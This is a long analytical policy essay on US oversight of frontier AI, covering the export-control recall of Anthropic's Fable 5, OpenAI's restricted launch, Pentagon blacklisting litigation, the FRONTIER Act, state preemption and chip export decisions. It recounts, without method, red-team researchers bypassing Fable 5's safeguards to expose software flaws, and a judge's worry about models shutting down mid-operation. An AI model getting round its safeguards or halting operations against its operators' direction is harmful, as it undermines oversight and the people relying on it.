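David Sacks, the former White House adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious safeguard failure that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly sent the letter as a last resort against a company that cared more about keeping its product on sale. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. Officials left other companies' models alone because none had passed the level Mythos set.

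This case holds regardless of how much damage Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, and only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from those abilities. Someone who finds one gap in the safeguards may find a wider one. Six companies were warning the officials, who had about a day to decide.

Anthropic described a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Its tests found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, but so could every model tested, including one of Anthropic's small, cheap ones. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a method that broadly unlocked the model's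 dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that every company's safeguards have small gaps, so applying the same standard to all of them would essentially halt new releases.

Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, although Anthropic had shown her the report. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

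The public evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. There is less evidence about what a determined attacker might have got with more time, which was the officials' real worry. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The letter is hard to defend if CAISI already held that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, but officials may have acted reasonably on what they knew if CAISI formed it only in the following two weeks. A dated finding from CAISI would show which happened.

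### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, sends these letters privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. They take effect at once, without a public rule. Just Security notes that they often come before broader public restrictions.

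Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 export control act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits Lutnick's letter badly, because the letter restricted every foreign national, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

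Lawyers mainly doubt that a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into a model that runs on American servers. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, never leave those servers, and the user receives only an answer. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and that those opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

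The government could reply that using a model gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice, called distillation. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, a court would probably not accept this argument, because the deemed export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

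Rozenshtein suggests a second reply, that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology, because the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. This would justify stopping dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which is disputed.

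The letter's legal basis was strongest where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights directly. But these employees may have included some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards, and Lutnick's second letter did not relax the requirement for them until two weeks later.

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible on its face, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it novel and uncertain. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little to decide.

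### OpenAI's release and the partner lists

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready for release while Fable 5 was still offline. According to Quartz (2026), the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to limit the launch, and OpenAI planned to start with about 20 partners. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The wider release followed in early July.

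The Anthropic export letter probably made it harder for OpenAI to refuse the request. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) advised clients that the review under Order 14409 might be voluntary on paper, but that the threat of sudden export controls made it risky to stay out. OpenAI might have agreed anyway. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says the company had already been working with officials on the release before the letter. Anthropic had chosen a similar limited release for its first Mythos model in April.

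The request did much less damage than the recall because OpenAI's customers waited a couple of weeks for a new product, whereas Anthropic's lost one they had already started using. The option of making an informal request before launch is therefore an argument for executive flexibility, provided the executive has good reasons for asking.

The arrangement soon seemed to be spreading. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding, through a new programme called Gold Eagle, which organisations could join Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. Until then the companies had chosen for themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House responded by calling participation "voluntary", in effect denying that it approves releases.

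The denial is correct about the law, since no statute requires a company to get approval, but it is less convincing about practice. In a post announcing the end of the controls, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official had also told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Dean Ball, who once advised Trump on AI and now often criticises his decisions, called this an "informal" licensing regime in Fortune (2026).

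Informal approval matters more when the officials who control access also want the product. In the spring the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations. Officials cited security, but Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that one source told the Wall Street Journal the extra users would take up computing capacity the government wanted for its own work. Both reasons may have been sincere. Without published criteria, an organisation the administration turned down would not know which reason led to the refusal.

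### The Pentagon's designations

Anthropic's other dispute with the administration was about the military's use of AI. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave it three days to drop them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without limits.

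In a social media post on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He then formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

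On 27 August, in a ruling on the section 3252 designation, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. She also found that it had denied the company a hearing and gone beyond the statute, though the department remained free to buy its AI elsewhere. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Its main argument was that Anthropic could tamper with models the military was using, but undisputed evidence showed that the company had no access to them once they were installed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic's chief executive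 about their contract talks to say that "we are very close here".

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on section 4713, upholding that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, because it did not want to manage military procurement during a war. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. It accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never interfered with an installed model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The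 majority also thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, had made a similar argument against Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a weaker reason for Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from using Claude in work that had nothing to do with the military.

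The rulings are compatible on the statutes, because Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. They conflict on motive, because one court saw retaliation and the other saw a failed contract negotiation in the same events. The judges did not divide simply by party. Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, but the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee. She had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

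Lin's injunction and the section 4713 designation were therefore both in force in the autumn. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged them to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not yet announced a decision.

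The case suggests that a statute may not restrain the executive by itself. Section 4713 required the department to follow certain procedures before excluding a supplier. The department did not follow them, and the majority called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). According to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, the majority reasoned that the missing steps would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If other courts agree, an official who has already decided can skip such steps at little risk.

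Lin's finding of retaliation does not prove that the June letter was also retaliation. Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the White House had been working with the company on Mythos since April. The White House also asked OpenAI to hold back a model two weeks after the letter. Lin could test the Pentagon's reasons because the department had to give her its internal record, but the public has no comparable record for the June letter.

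### What the Supreme Court's limits imply

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the tariff ruling of February 2026, three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Under the doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that a statute gives the executive power over a matter of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used it in 2022 against a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal, and in 2023 against Biden's cancellation of student debt.

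Legion invoked the doctrine against the June letter, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, regards this as Legion's most consequential argument. Commerce had never used its powers in this way, and the letter led to the worldwide recall of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government could reply that Congress clearly authorised controls on emerging technologies in 2018, that the letter concerned one company, and that judges should defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did. A challenger might do better to argue more simply that remote use is not an export, since a court could accept that without deciding how important AI is.

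Such a challenge is harder to bring against export controls because they are exempt from ordinary judicial review. Lin considered whether the Pentagon's memo was reasonable, but a company would have difficulty getting a court to do the same for an export control letter. It would have to argue mainly that the letter went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

Their short duration protects these letters even more from court rulings. The tariffs lasted long enough for the Supreme Court to rule on them, but a control that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge rules. Anthropic sued the Pentagon but negotiated with Commerce, and HSF Kramer concluded from the two disputes that negotiation may bring faster and better results than litigation. Supreme Court rulings are therefore likely to restrain long-running policies more than short emergency orders.

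A ruling against the letters might also leave the executive with no compulsory way to stop a truly dangerous hosted model until Congress passed a better law. Officials could still ask companies for voluntary cooperation, as they did with OpenAI, but courts would have no order to review.

### Speed and repair

The letter came less than 24 hours after Amazon's call. Measured from that call, it was the fastest binding action the US government has taken on frontier AI. It was fast because one department could act alone under an existing statute and nobody had to establish the facts first. Officials and Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence behind the decision.

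If the letter was a mistake, correcting it took 18 days, which was faster than the courts. Lin's judgment came six months after Hegseth's post, and the section 4713 designation was still standing after almost nine months. But a company has little bargaining power while its main product is offline. The new filter dealt with the bypass that had alarmed the government. The promises to coordinate on future models went further, so it is unclear whether Commerce relented because the danger had passed or because it had got something else it wanted. Customers had no part in the talks. Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business.

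The remedy was also a poor match for the risk. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the letter by keeping Fable 5 open to Americans, including criminals, while cutting off hospitals and banks in allied countries. It shut out everyone only because it couldn't make that check.

The government has still not published a standard for deciding when a bypass justifies such an order. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started to write one for the industry. Their draft would score a bypass on four things:

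- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's discovery would score low on the scale's first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale is sensible, but the companies writing it make the products it would be used to rate. Officials could adopt a similar scale after hearing from people outside those companies.

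### What a statutory process would have changed

Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The Atlantic Council and Rasser each propose one.

| | June 2026 | Atlantic Council | Rasser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an order | A day of calls | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Emergency review of up to 72 hours |
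| Who judges the evidence | Officials, in private | CAISI, in a written finding | A new independent agency built on CAISI |
| Remedy | Licence for every foreign national | Restriction under published criteria | Anything from a patch to a temporary restriction |
| Time limit | None | 30 days, unless officials renew it with new evidence | Lapses without a written decision within 30 days |

Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, congressional committees would also have received the finding within 48 hours. Either process would probably have produced a narrower order, or at least one that outsiders could examine. Both include automatic time limits, which are harder to evade than the procedures the Pentagon skipped because the order expires without a judge having to cancel it.

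If the danger was real, the Atlantic Council's rule could have kept officials from blocking the model before it caused harm, which is the purpose of a block. Nobody had reported any harm from the bypass on 12 June, so officials could not have shown that harm was broad and ongoing, however alarming the evidence. Rasser's standard of a credible and acute threat avoids this problem, but it would have left Fable 5 online for up to three days while the agency checked Amazon's claim.

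A statute could instead let officials block the model first and review the decision within three days. Suppose the danger has a one in ten chance of being real. Let H be the average harm from each extra day online if it is real, and C the average harm from each day offline if it is not. Reviewing first causes an average harm of 0.3H and blocking first causes 2.7C, so blocking first is better if H is more than nine times C.

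The same numbers can be applied to the 18-day shutdown. A three-day review that restored a safe model would have saved 15 days, worth 13.5C on average. If reviewers wrongly cleared one dangerous model in five, a dangerous model would spend 15 more days online in 2 per cent of cases, causing an average harm of 0.3H. The longer shutdown would then be better only if H was more than 45 times C. If reviewers missed only one in twenty, H would have to be more than 180 times C. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better testing would let the government safely restore a model sooner.

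CAISI does not yet have the resources for this. Rasser says it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and he cites an estimate that an equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. He thinks a 72-hour review is still feasible because the testers would be checking one specific claim against their pre-release test results. That is plausible for a single bypass in a model they know well, but less so for a new kind of danger or a company that has never given CAISI access.

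Neither proposal deals fully with informal requests like the one to OpenAI. A company that wants good relations with the government will often agree to a request that officials cannot enforce, and a strict procedure for formal orders gives officials a reason to make informal requests instead. A statute could require agencies to record any request to delay or limit a release and report it to Congress within a few days. This would add little delay in an emergency and let legislators see whether officials were asking every company with a comparable model or only some.

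## Congress and the US states as AI overseers

Only Congress can enact the limits that lawyers and think tanks proposed after the June letter, and it has been discussing rules for frontier AI since 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent body to license advanced models. Over the autumn, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited company heads, researchers and campaigners to nine private forums on AI. No law on frontier models followed. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (February 2026) listed one enacted bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

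### The federal bills

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there. On 1 July, within six weeks of the House vote, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, before it had affected anyone (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

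A bill to regulate the companies themselves took another year. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). By September it had not moved beyond referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

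The FRONTIER Act would cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used for his reporting requirement. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of duties. Every covered company would publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of serious safety incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed outside assessor with access to their unredacted records.

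The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It provides for two kinds of order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis. It lapses after 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. The secretary must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time.

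Under these rules Lutnick could still have shut down Fable 5 within a day, or restricted it only for certain users. But he would have had to state the basis for his order and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which Commerce had to justify the order, and then gone to court. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as the foreign military intelligence risk that Lutnick cited in June.

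Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a narrower shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to turn off their systems, and the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The incident requirement, like the Atlantic Council's test of ongoing harm, would guard against false alarms, but it would not have covered Fable 5 in June.

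### Should stricter state laws survive?

The House bills have drawn objections at every stage over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Their sponsors have changed the preemption clause twice.

| | June draft | July bill | November redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules overridden | Rules on model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only rules weaker than the federal ones |
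| Expiry | Three years, unless Congress renews it | None | Not yet published |

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) names Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, as one of the signers. The July bill addressed part of the complaint by narrowing the subjects it covered, but its sponsors also dropped the expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would override state rules immediately, while the federal system of outside assessors would take years to build.

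Under the bill, Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for assessors, and the largest companies would not have to hire one until a year after Commerce licensed the first. These companies could go about a year and a half without an assessment even if Commerce met its deadline, and agencies often miss such deadlines. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to remain until their replacements were ready. A clause delaying preemption until then would close this gap with little downside.

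On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a redraft that keeps any state law more protective than the federal one. Under this "floor", it can be hard to tell which law is more protective. The FRONTIER Act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, and a Utah bill that Fiefia wrote gave them 15 days, so the federal rule is stricter on timing. If a state's rule allowed 15 days but covered twice as many companies, a court would have to decide which rule protected people more.

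The technology industry prefers a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a serious objection to fifty different laws on chatbots or age checks, but it applies less to frontier laws, because the few companies that train models above 10²⁶ operations are not small. Fiefia replied that three years is "a lifetime in AI", so a freeze that long could leave states unable to respond to a new danger.

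### Committees, lobbying and votes

In veto-player theory, the House, the Senate and the president can each block a bill, but committee leaders can also block one. Two House committees have a claim to jurisdiction over the FRONTIER Act. A single panel on AI might settle such claims, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one. According to Lau and colleagues, Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers but lost the Democratic leadership contest on 1 December to Schumer, who has not given a view on the proposal.

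Companies have also lobbied successfully against particular bills. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a campaign that removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. The act would have let American buyers claim AI chips before companies could sell them to China. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

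Divided government will add to these obstacles. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so a frontier law will need the votes of at least four Republican senators in the new Congress. If Trump vetoes it, overriding him will take the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Trahan may still advance her redraft without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes.

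Congress can act quickly when the president agrees. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy projects and makes new data centres plan to cover the cost of the electricity they need, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. This appears to be the bill that senators introduced in September and advanced by 73 votes to 25 on 9 November, in which case it took about three months. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also had the president's support. But Trump has ruled out federal rules on frontier models. His opposition doesn't explain why Congress passed no such rules in 2023 and 2024, when Biden wanted it to legislate.

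### The president's decisions on AI chips

Congress has come closer to taking a decision away from the president on AI chip exports than on any other part of AI policy. Under the 2018 export control act, the Commerce Department decides which chips companies may sell to China. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within Biden's limits, but in April 2025 Trump's administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which in practice stopped sales. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration promised to grant the licences. In August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales, although the 2018 act forbids fees for considering a licence application.

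In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had been preparing tighter controls and thought the president agreed with them. Then Huang telephoned Trump and recommended the sales, and the White House abandoned the plan, according to officials quoted in Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*. One call to the president also undid months of staff work in May 2026, when the signing was cancelled.

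The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Lau and colleagues add that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told members of Congress that the company had shown Commerce's proposed safeguards for such sales to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Teter then joined a call with US officials to present the Chinese companies' position. A Commerce spokesperson answered that agencies have long discussed licence conditions with applicants. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the changes.

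The timing of both decisions may be a sign of distortion, since each followed a conversation with Huang, whose company stood to gain. The administration also had reasons that a good-faith official might accept. It was negotiating with China over trade and rare minerals, and Lutnick saw merit in Huang's argument that Chinese firms should stay dependent on American technology. A president can bargain with a chip licence much more easily than with a ban written into a statute.

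Congress learned much of this without passing a law. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. Mast was willing to expose an administration of his own party, but he published the records more than six months after the approvals, when Nvidia was already a political liability.

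### Why the president could veto a block

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 decision. FDD Action (2026), which endorsed the bill, explained that it would apply to AI chips the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. As introduced, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require Commerce to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a sale to China, Russia or four other countries. The notice would name the buyer and the number of chips. Officials would also have to certify that the chips would not help the buyer's country with military or intelligence work, cause shortages for American customers, or reduce America's lead in computing power.

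Congress could then block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. A joint resolution becomes law in the same way as a bill, so the president can veto it. Hundreds of statutes once gave Congress an easier method, letting one or both chambers cancel an executive decision by a simple vote. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), after the House voted to reverse immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, stay in the United States. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only through a measure that passes both chambers and goes to the president.

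A president who approved an arms sale will usually veto a resolution against it, so blocking the sale takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate fell well short of overriding him. Congressional review can still change a sale. In 1986 Ronald Reagan dropped Stinger missiles from a package for Saudi Arabia, and the Senate then upheld his veto of the resolution against the sale by one vote.

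The 30-day limit makes it even harder for Congress to block chip sales. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If Congress passed its resolution on day 20, the president could wait until after the deadline, and Commerce could then issue the licence. Congress would have to pass the resolution in little more than two weeks to leave any time to override a veto.

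Congress could instead require both chambers to approve a licence before it took effect. This would satisfy *Chadha*, because the approval would itself be a law, and either chamber could stop a sale by a simple majority vote or by doing nothing. Voting on every licence would be a heavy burden for Congress, since for the H200 chip alone Commerce approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or assemblers. Requiring one vote for each new class of chip would be more practical.

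Mast's bill also contained provisions that required no later vote. It would cancel existing licences and make Commerce refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration had sent Congress a national security strategy on chips, which would shift the burden of delay onto the executive. But the bill set no standard for the strategy's quality, so a president eager to resume sales could submit a thin one.

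### The 2027 defence bill

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Defence bills have passed every year for half a century, so a president who dislikes one clause has to threaten to veto the whole military budget. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days, the only override of his first term.

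Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed. He gave it on 3 December 2026, shortly before the hearing with Huang, according to Eastland. The White House has also signalled support for some of the measures. But neither chamber had voted on the final package by 4 December, and its text was not yet public.

Lau and colleagues describe the central provision as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland describes it as a ban of at least 18 months on chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so if Eastland's account is right, the ban would prevent him or the next president from reversing that policy. It would not settle the H200 question that started the fight unless the final text also includes the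 30-day review.

Legislating through the defence bill makes the process less open. Leaders negotiated the wording in private, and most members will have little time to read it inside a very long bill, much as House members did with the moratorium in 2025. The chip measures did at least have nearly a year of public debate, unlike the moratorium.

### Can Congress protect an AI regulator from the president?

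Several proposals rely on an agency that the president does not control. Rasser wants one to review claims that a model is dangerous, and Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, proposes one for AI safety. For ninety years Congress could make such agencies independent by letting the president dismiss their members only for serious faults, such as neglect of duty.

The Supreme Court largely closed that route on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but "may not foist those agencies upon the President", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The ruling's reasoning extends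 to agencies that write binding rules, judge cases or sue companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That reasoning would almost certainly cover an agency with authority to stop an AI model.

On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

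Supporters of the ruling argue that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if the president controls it. This is a reasonable argument about the democratic mandate for AI oversight. But under presidential control, a company favoured by the president could hope to have an unwelcome regulator dismissed.

Congress can still require Senate confirmation for the agency's leaders, make the agency follow set procedures, and require a quorum or a supermajority for its decisions. Suppose a five-member AI commission had three members from the president's party, and the law let the chair stop a model for a week but required four votes to extend the order. The president's party could not keep a model off the market for more than a week without a vote from the other side. If the president dismissed the two opposition members, the commission could not extend any order. That would deter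 a president who wanted to punish a company from dismissing them, but not one who wanted no regulation. The National Labor Relations Board lacked the quorum to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

Congress can also have one body assess the risks of AI models and leave decisions about their release to another. Its auditors at the Government Accountability Office could test models, or check an agency's tests, and publish the results. They could not stop a release, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to the head of that office. But a president who ignored a warning they had published would face pressure to explain why.

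The FRONTIER Act does not try to make oversight within the government independent of the president. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge of AI security and could issue or lift an emergency order without that official's agreement. Private assessors would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. They would be somewhat independent of the president, but Commerce would license them and the companies would hire them.

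### Order 14365 and state laws

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump pursued the same aim through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme. Senators had tried to attach the moratorium to the same programme six months earlier.

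A president cannot cancel a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order works through lawsuits and money. Congress's refusal to pass the moratorium weakens the order's legal position, because in the 1952 steel case from which Justice Jackson's scale comes, several justices counted it against President Truman that Congress had earlier declined to grant the power he used. On 1 July 2026, two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

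The pressure seems to have worked in some states before any court ruled. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a lighter law while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over the original. But Colorado's governor and legislators had wanted to revise the original well before Trump's order, so they might have done so anyway.

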